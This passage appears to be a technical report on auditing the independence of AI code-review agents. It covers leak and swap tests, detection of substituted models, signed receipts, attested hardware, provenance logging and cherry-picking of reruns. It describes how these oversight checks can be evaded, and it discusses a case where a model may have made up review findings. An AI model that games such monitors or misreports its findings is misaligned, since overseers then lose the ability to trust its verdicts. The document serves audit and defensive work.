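$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

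The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that this kind of leak occurs in less than about 1% of sessions. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

The limit applies only to the conditions of the test, such as the model, the account, the settings and the delay between sessions. It also holds only if the test always detects a leak. A reviewer might have the marker in its context and not repeat it, especially if the marker looks like a password. The auditor can measure how often this happens by giving the marker to some reviewers. If the test detects the marker only half the time, the limit doubles to about 2%. Three hundred trials in one afternoon may also all reach the same few servers, in which case they are not independent.

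### Swapping the author's transcript

The author's opinion could influence a review without any recognisable string passing between the sessions. To test for this, the auditor keeps the reviewer's declared inputs identical and changes only the author's session. The author argues in half the runs that losing the count at a restart is acceptable, and in the other half that it is a serious fault. The harness then discards any code the author wrote and gives every reviewer the same prepared diff.

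If the review has context independence, verdicts should have the same distribution in both groups. The auditor should alternate between the two kinds of run, because a change on the provider's servers halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of the transcript. Each reviewer should start soon after its author, before any cached state expires.

A swap test needs more runs than a marker test because verdicts vary by chance. Suppose 60% of reviews pass in each group of 300. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

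$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} \approx 0.078.$$

The author's transcript could still change the pass rate by nearly eight percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 4,600 reviews in each group. The limit that Su and colleagues proved for output-only tests also applies here, so both tests could miss influence that appears only on rare inputs.

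If the auditor finds a difference, the swap test does not identify its source. A file left in the reviewer's container and state retained by the provider would look the same. The auditor would first have to rule out a cause on the operator's side by comparing the recorded requests and the contents of the containers.

### Detecting a different model

Tests for substituted models face a similar difficulty, because honest providers also change a model's outputs through their settings. *API-TAIL* addresses this by running the claimed model locally and measuring how surprising each returned text is to it. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives that token. Let $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ be the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model itself would produce at that point. The score for a whole response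 is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

A response from the claimed model should score near zero, while one from another model often contains tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model, which raises its score. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method adjusts the sampling temperature in its calculation until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set how many are permitted, the auditor simulates 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most tolerant threshold.

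The researchers tested this on 26 honest endpoints that served two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any endpoint. They then built mixtures in which another model supplied 10% of the responses. The method detected at least 69% of these mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on one GPU.

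The weakest result came from an older release of the same Qwen model. When the substitute responses came from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the method detected none of the 10% mixtures and 7% of the 25% mixtures. When they came from the same release on another company's servers, it detected 69% of the 10% mixtures. Detection can therefore depend as much on how a provider runs the substitute as on which model it is.

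API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. Auditors of those models instead compare answers with known fingerprints. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial resellers and tested 24 of their endpoints directly. It reports a substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific model other than the one claimed, and it does not treat a match as proof that the seller intended to deceive.

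*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that serve a quantised model, substitute models at random, recognise benchmark questions or limit the information they return. A dishonest provider that recognises an audit could answer it with the right model and use a cheaper one for real reviews, so audits should resemble ordinary traffic. Even then, 200 honest responses are weak evidence of which model produced one particular verdict.

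### Signed receipts

Evidence about a particular reply has to come from the system that produced it. A provider could sign a receipt for each call,

$$\mathrm{Sign}_{sk_P}\big(H(\text{request}),\ H(\text{reply}),\ m,\ t\big),$$

where $sk_P$ is the provider's private key, $m$ the served model and $t$ the time. An auditor could compare the first digest with `h_req` and the second with a digest of the stored reply. An operator could no longer invent a reply or change a "fail" to a "pass" in the reviewer's raw output. The receipt would still be the provider's own statement, so it would not help an auditor who suspects the provider of substituting the model or adding text.

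Phala runs a gateway to models on protected hardware and issues receipts that refer to more detailed evidence. Each claim about the server has a status and a source. For example, a claim that the server ran on protected hardware may rest directly on the hardware's signature, or on another program that checked it. Phala verifies Privatemode, a similar service, through a separate measured program, so a customer who insists on direct hardware evidence would have to exclude Privatemode.

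The details are in a separate session record that the receipt identifies, so an auditor has to save both. Phala advises customers to treat a claim marked "unknown" as unproven and to decide in advance whether to accept a server whose security software is out of date.

### Attested hardware

Confidential inference runs a model on processors and GPUs that isolate the model's memory from the rest of the machine. The customer checks the hardware's signed digest of the software, as with an attested harness, and can then send an encrypted prompt that only this software can read.

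An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. Phala warns that a valid GPU attestation does not by itself prove which weights or serving software ran. To prove which weights ran, the measured software would have to hash them as it loaded them and include the hash in a signed statement. An auditor checking for retained state would have to read the code and confirm that it starts each session without a leftover cache. If the software had the fault that Zhang and Yang found, a correct measurement would only confirm that the faulty software was running.

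Routers need separate evidence because they sit between the operator and the provider and can read or alter everything they forward. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that handles prompts and replies only inside protected hardware. The customer's software checks the hardware's signed measurement before sending anything. The router then passes the bytes unchanged to one of a fixed set of providers. The router's owner still handles accounts and billing but cannot read or edit the messages.

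Xie and colleagues tested four kinds of attack by a router's owner, including changes to tool calls and theft of passwords. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds to each request. The part of AEGIS that handles messages has 851 lines of code, so a customer can realistically inspect it. In a small trial, two coding agents searched that part for ten planted security faults. One found eight and the other found all ten.

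A router like this should prevent a reseller from quietly sending a GPT-5 request to a much smaller model, because the requested model's name arrives unchanged at an approved provider. This protection depends on the provider being honest, and it gives no evidence about what happens after the request arrives. The router's owner also chooses the provider account, so several customers could still share one cache.

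All of this depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. AEGIS explicitly excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. Someone who stole a key with TEE.fail, the 2025 attack on AMD and Intel systems, could sign a measurement of software that never ran. A model provider has the physical access this attack requires. Confidential inference therefore protects better against a dishonest reseller who rents protected machines than against a provider that owns them.

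### Recomputing a sample of replies

A verifier with the model's weights can rerun a recorded request and compare the outputs. This tests the served model and any hidden context together. If the reviewer's reply depended on the author's reasoning in a retained cache, rerunning the model on only the declared inputs would often produce different tokens.

Random sampling normally prevents such a comparison, because the same request can have many valid replies. *DiFR* (2025) solves this by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, which fixes the random choices. An unaltered reply should then closely match the verifier's calculation, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The method detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 output tokens with an AUC above 0.999. An AUC of 1 means that every altered output is rated more suspicious than every unaltered one, while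 0.5 is no better than chance.

A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and reaches the same accuracy with only two output tokens. It requires the provider to record and send those fingerprints, whereas the first version uses the reply itself.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces outputs bit for bit on Nvidia hardware. The provider has to record the exact weights in the format it used, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processed together. Standard software can round numbers differently when the batch size changes. The method does not work with certain operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

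The verifier does not have to repeat every calculation. If a fraction $p$ of the provider's records are false and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 300$, this is about 95%. The calculation is the same as for the marker test, and the result hardly depends on whether the provider has ten thousand records or ten million. Sampling works well against a provider that cheats routinely to save money, but it is unlikely to catch one false record among millions. For an important review, the auditor should therefore ask for that specific reply to be recomputed.

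The verifier also needs everything the model received, including any hidden system message, or a genuine reply will fail to match. An auditor can obtain all of this for an open-weight model that the operator hosts. For a closed model, the provider would have to do the recomputation itself or give its weights and hidden instructions to someone the auditor trusts.

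## How to audit a claim of independence

Suppose the login change went live three months ago, and an outside auditor now receives the operator's manifests, signed verdicts, archived files and transcripts. The operator claims that an independent agent reviewed the change. The auditor has to work out how much of that claim the records support.

### Fix the claim first

"An independent agent reviewed this change" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "Session `rev-7f3a` received the specification, the diff with digest `h_diff`, the test log and the approved instructions. It received nothing else from the author's session, and it returned 'pass' before the merge." The auditor should write down the testable version before opening the records, because a claim is easy to narrow afterwards until it fits the records.

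Even perfect records can't show what a model would have done with other inputs. Ku and Siddiqui distinguish claims about this from claims that a record is intact or that it shows the basis of a decision. The login records cannot show whether the reviewer would have failed the change if the specification had mentioned restarts. To find out, the auditor would need to rerun the same model or use tests that someone ran and saved at the time.

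The model may no longer be available. In a census of 22 retired models, Siddiqui found that the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. A replacement model is a poor substitute. Ku and Siddiqui compared saved answers from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as its replacement. The two models made different decisions in 19 of 50 cases, although some settings also differed.

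The auditor's independence also needs evidence. Ku and Siddiqui require the auditor's signature, made with a key that neither the operator nor whoever assembled the records controls. They would label an audit by the operator's own compliance team non-independent rather than weakly independent.

### Work through the records

The auditor should begin with digests that the operator cannot change, such as a chain link sent out after the merge, a log receipt or a gateway's record. Ideally, the auditor gets these directly from whoever holds them, before telling the operator which reviews the audit will examine. If no outside digest exists, the remaining checks mostly test whether the operator's records agree with one another.

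The auditor next checks the signatures and the order of events. The manifest's signature should predate the first request, the verdict's should follow the last reply, and the merge should come last. Correctly formatted records can fail these tests because, as Ku and Siddiqui point out, standard format checks cannot compare two times or establish that a signature is genuine. Implausible timing, such as twenty model calls in two seconds, also needs an explanation.

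The auditor then recomputes the digests from the archived bytes, using separate software in case the operator's script has a fault. After confirming that the archived first request matches `h_req`, the auditor reads it and assigns every part to a listed item.

A manifest may list an item that the reviewer should not have had. The example manifest includes `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions, along with the three declared inputs. If the reviewer's role does not permit such files, the operator broke its own rule, even though the file is listed and its digest matches.

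The auditor should also trace each permitted item to its source. The diff should match the author's recorded output, and the test log should come from a run that the harness started. For `AGENTS.md`, the auditor needs the edit history, because the author's session could have changed the file before the review. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that text from a web page or tool can contain a forged statement of its origin. The harness should therefore label the source when the text arrives.

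The auditor looks for missing sessions by searching all records for the same task or diff digest, following the `previous` links and asking about every gap. Finally, the auditor marks each check as passed, failed or impossible. The result must show the impossible checks, or a reader may assume they passed.

| Claim | Record | Check | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer had its own session | Certificates, session identifiers and parent sessions | Keys differ, and the session is not a fork or continuation of the author's | The harness used each key for one conversation |
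| The context was clean at the start | First request and list of the starting state | Every part belongs to a declared item | The harness sent the archived request, and the provider added nothing |
| The reviewer received exactly the permitted inputs | Manifest, archived files and tool results | Digests match, and each item is permitted and has a known source | The harness recorded every tool result |
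| The stated model answered | Model name in each reply, or a provider's receipt | The name matches the request in every call | The provider names the model truthfully |
| This session produced the verdict | Raw reply and signed verdict | The reply's digest matches the signed one, and the merge server used that verdict | The operator did not invent the reply |
| Nobody changed the records later | Digest held by an outside party | The recomputed chain gives the same digest | The outside party did not help the operator |
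| No review is missing | Registrations and outcomes | Every registered attempt has an outcome | The operator ran no unregistered reviews |

### The Cross-Context Review records

The Cross-Context Review study, which compared reviews in new and old sessions, is a real example of this kind of audit. Before analysing the follow-up, Song checked all 900 session records against the raw files. The 540 reviews by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models each had a requested model name, a call duration and a timestamp.

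The 360 reviews by Claude had much weaker records. Song ran them through Claude Code, where the main session copied the findings into structured files. The files do not include the raw replies, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. These timestamps leave no evidence of when each review ran, though they may only mean that a script wrote the files together.

The problem was worse in the third run of single reviews in the session that wrote the item, which was part of the baseline rather than the new-session method. There, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. This could be innocent, because a model that saves findings with a script may put their text in the script. But the same match would appear if the model had made up the findings while writing the script. The raw replies could have shown which had happened.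 Without them, Song excluded the run.

The excluded run had a low score, and Song reports that including it would have made the new-session method's lead over single same-session reviews statistically significant (p = 0.043 instead of 0.26). Song treats the remaining Claude records as unverified.

The audit also found 14 calls to the other models that had failed because of timeouts, crashes or unreadable output. The original scoring had counted them as reviews that found no errors. In a merge pipeline, the same mistake could count a reviewer's crash as an approval.

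A manifest and a signed record for each session would have settled some of these doubts:

| Doubt | What would have settled it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewing model write the findings? | The raw reply, with a digest that the harness signed on arrival | Whether the person running the harness invented the reply |
| When did each review run? | A nonce in the first request and an outside timestamp on the verdict | The exact time between those two points |
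| What prompt did the reviewer receive? | The complete first request and its digest, `h_req` | Any text the provider added |
| Which model answered? | The model name in each reply, or a signed receipt | Which weights the provider loaded |
| Did the review finish? | A signed outcome for every attempt, including errors | Attempts that nobody recorded |
| Could GPT-5.4 open the answer files? | A list of the working directory's contents and a log of tool calls | Whether the list and the log were complete |

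Signing the 360 result files afterwards would not have helped, because the signatures on the doubtful run would also be valid. Song offers the records to other researchers, who can use them to recompute the study's figures but not to check where the findings came from. For that, the harness has to hash each reply as it arrives, before any model can rewrite it.

### Recording each transfer of state

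An input is harder to trace to its source when it has passed through several sessions. The author's remark about restarts might go into a memory file, then a summary, and then the reviewer's first request. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves information between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. They identify eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool result, assembling a prompt, compacting a conversation and giving work to a sub-agent.

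Each record includes a digest of the previous one and has six groups of fields:

- the kind of transfer, its step and session, and the time
- who acted, and under which permission or approval
- identifiers, digests and labels for the information that went in
- the same details for what came out, with a pointer to the full text
- the checks that ran, their results and whether they used a model
- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers for saved copies of the files, transcript and memory, tied to the model server's cache and session

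The labels describe how trustworthy and sensitive the information is. Since each output can be the next transfer's input, an auditor can trace the remark about restarts back to the author's session.

Many commercial providers don't show customers their cache identifiers, so the harness sets a flag in the last group of fields when they are missing. After a rollback in such cases, it also either resends the prompt without server state or adds a new opening so that the old cache cannot match. Without the flag, an empty field could mean that the cache was clean or that nobody checked. The design requires the flag only for actions and rollbacks, but an independence audit would also need it at the start of the reviewer's session.

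Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. The faults included a forged source label, a reused approval, a lost instruction and a cache left over after a rollback. The full records revealed 118 of the 120 faults with no false alarms. Checks that needed no model call found 110, missing only cases where a summary lost a paraphrased instruction. Ordinary traces of model and tool activity revealed 28 faults and led to false alarms on 42 of the 120 normal runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 faults, with no false alarms.

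The full records also identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the input and output fields, and to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields. These results support recording where information came from, but they are weak evidence about detection rates in real pipelines, because the researchers designed both the faults and the records. They also depend on the harness being sound and the operator being unable to rewrite the stored records.

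Writing the records added little overhead. Each one typically took 12 to 22 microseconds to write, or 82 for compaction, and the average record was 524 bytes. A run with a thousand transfers would add about half a megabyte, not counting the full texts. Checking whether a summary has lost an instruction can require another model call, which takes far longer.

### Judge records in ATOBench and ATM

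Researchers who use language models as judges face a similar problem, since readers have to trust that each judge saw only what it was meant to see. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents that search for security flaws respond to misleading answers from their target. Other model sessions judged the agents' 450 reports without being told which agent had written each one.

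For every judge call, the researchers recorded separate digests of the judge's instructions and evidence packet, the requested model, the version of Claude Code, the output and a receipt. Each judge worked in a read-only folder, with no saved session and no web access. This record is close to a reviewer's manifest. An auditor with the packets could confirm what the researchers supplied, but the listed fields include neither the served model nor a digest of the complete request. Claude Code did not expose the temperature setting.

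The judges were also instructed not to open parent folders. An auditor would want to know whether the software enforced this, because a judge that could read other folders might have found the agents' names.

Two judges labelled all 450 reports and agreed on 416. Both used GLM-5.2, which was also one of the five models under test, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. A human security expert then checked every report without seeing the judges' decisions, which is much stronger support for the final labels.

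*ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes an audit that led to a more modest claim. ATM is software that decides which changes may go ahead when several coding agents want to edit the same files. For its benchmark, a human fixed the rules, an agent generated the test cases, and a separate process without access to ATM's output produced the expected answers. Codex then audited a frozen version of the code and returned "pass with caveats", with no serious findings.

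The auditor was supposed to work without the expected answers. The exported data left out three fields that would have revealed them but kept two others, one showing whether changes were safe to make in parallel and the other whether a later check should catch a problem. Huang therefore calls the procedure a "label-retained blind audit" and does not claim it was strictly double-blind.

Anyone with the exported data can check that description by looking for the two fields. An auditor of the login review could be just as specific. If the diff contained the author's comment about restarts, the auditor should conclude that the reviewer did not receive the author's transcript, but not that it was unaware of the author's opinion. The roles in Huang's benchmark all belonged to the same project, so the audit separated their information but did not provide an outside check.

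### One clean review out of many

A review can pass all these checks and still mislead if the operator selected it from several. Suppose a reviewer overlooks the restart fault and passes the diff in 30% of runs. If the operator runs five reviews, the probability of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

An operator can run five reviews, submit the one they prefer and discard the rest. The submitted review can still have a clean context and valid signatures. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can put the same nonce in all five reviews.

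Selective reporting can also happen without intent to deceive. In the first version, Song tested only one of the three runs, and it was the only one where the new-session method came first. Song could correct the conclusion because the records of all three runs still existed.

One remedy is to register each review before it starts. The harness sends an entry to an outside log with the task, the digests of the diff and manifest, and the rule for using the result. The rule might allow one review, with a retry only after a crash. The log assigns the entry the next sequence number and returns a receipt. When the session ends, the harness files the outcome under that number, even if the session crashed or someone stopped it.

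The log should number the reviews, because an operator could number only the ones it wanted to keep. An auditor can then compare the number of registrations with the number of outcomes. A customer learns much more from "one fail and one pass from two registered reviews" than from "pass".

The operator also has to fix the rule beforehand, or it could decide which results count after seeing them. Song set the exclusion rules before recalculating all the results, but after seeing some of their effects on the scores. Publishing the results with and without the exclusions lets readers judge the effect.

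Some registered reviews may never have an outcome. In *ATOBench*, Chen and colleagues handled missing results by counting them first as all failures and then as all successes. In one test, agents succeeded in 13 of the 21 cases with a known result, and another five cases had no usable result, so the success rate across all 26 was between 50% and 69%. An auditor can do the same for an operator's reviews. If 30 of 40 registered reviews passed, six failed and four have no outcome, the pass rate is between 75% and 85%.

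Registration cannot prevent private rehearsals, but it makes them less useful because the registered review is a new run. In the example, that run still has only a 30% chance of passing. The operator could use rehearsals to find a model or a set of instructions that passes more often, which is a reason to approve both in advance. The provider's usage records may reveal requests that belong to no registered session, unless the operator rehearsed through another account or on its own machines.

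If the model is still available, the auditor can also resend the archived first request. For a reviewer without tools, this needs only the request and the recorded settings. If 20 repeats give 6 passes and 14 fails, the original pass is weak evidence that the change is sound, whether or not the operator selected it.

### Wording the conclusion

An auditor could replace the word "independent" with a phrase that matches the evidence. Each phrase in the scale below also requires the evidence for the phrases before it.

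| Conclusion | Evidence needed | Whom the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Separate sessions recorded" | Different identifiers and keys for author and reviewer | Operator and provider |
| "Recorded inputs match the permitted list" | Signed manifest, archived files and approved digests | Operator and provider |
| "Records unchanged since [time]" | A digest held outside the operator's control | Operator, for what it first recorded, and provider |
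| "Sent inputs confirmed by [name]" | An outside gateway's record of every request | Gateway and provider |
| "Served inputs attested by the provider" | A provider's signed statement about everything the model processed | Provider |

For the last phrase, the provider's statement would have to cover any hidden system message and retained state as well as the operator's request, so a signed receipt for the request alone is not enough. None of these phrases means that errors are independent.

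The scale does not cover selection either, so the conclusion should include the number of attempts and list what the auditor could not check. For the login review, it might read:

> The gateway operator confirmed which inputs were sent. The reviewer received the specification, diff, test log, approved instructions and `AGENTS.md`, which the author's session had not edited. The log contains two registered reviews of this diff, one that crashed and one that passed. We could not check for unregistered reviews, text added by the provider or state stored on the provider's servers.

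### Cost and confidentiality

Stronger conclusions cost more to support. The main expenses are usually running a gateway or log outside the operator's control and paying someone to trace the inputs, rather than storage. A record of separate sessions may be enough for a spelling correction in the documentation, but a change to login security justifies a gateway and registration, because one bad merge could cost far more than either.

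A gateway that records requests can also read the operator's code and customer data. A log that receives only salted digests reveals much less, but it cannot be used to confirm what the harness sent. The operator has to choose between giving another party access and accepting a weaker conclusion. As a compromise, the gateway can store only digests and times and delete the text immediately, but the operator then has to trust whoever runs it to do so.

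An auditor is similarly limited, and cannot find an undeclared sentence in the first request from digests alone. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers and a restricted or encrypted store for full texts. The operator could let the auditor read the texts on the operator's premises, or reveal only a random sample that the auditor chooses after the digests are fixed.

The archived files also have to last as long as the claim. Ku and Siddiqui note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years, but automatic logs for a minimum of only six months. If an operator deleted the first request after six months and kept the signed manifest, an auditor in the second year could verify the signature on `h_req` but could no longer read what the reviewer received.
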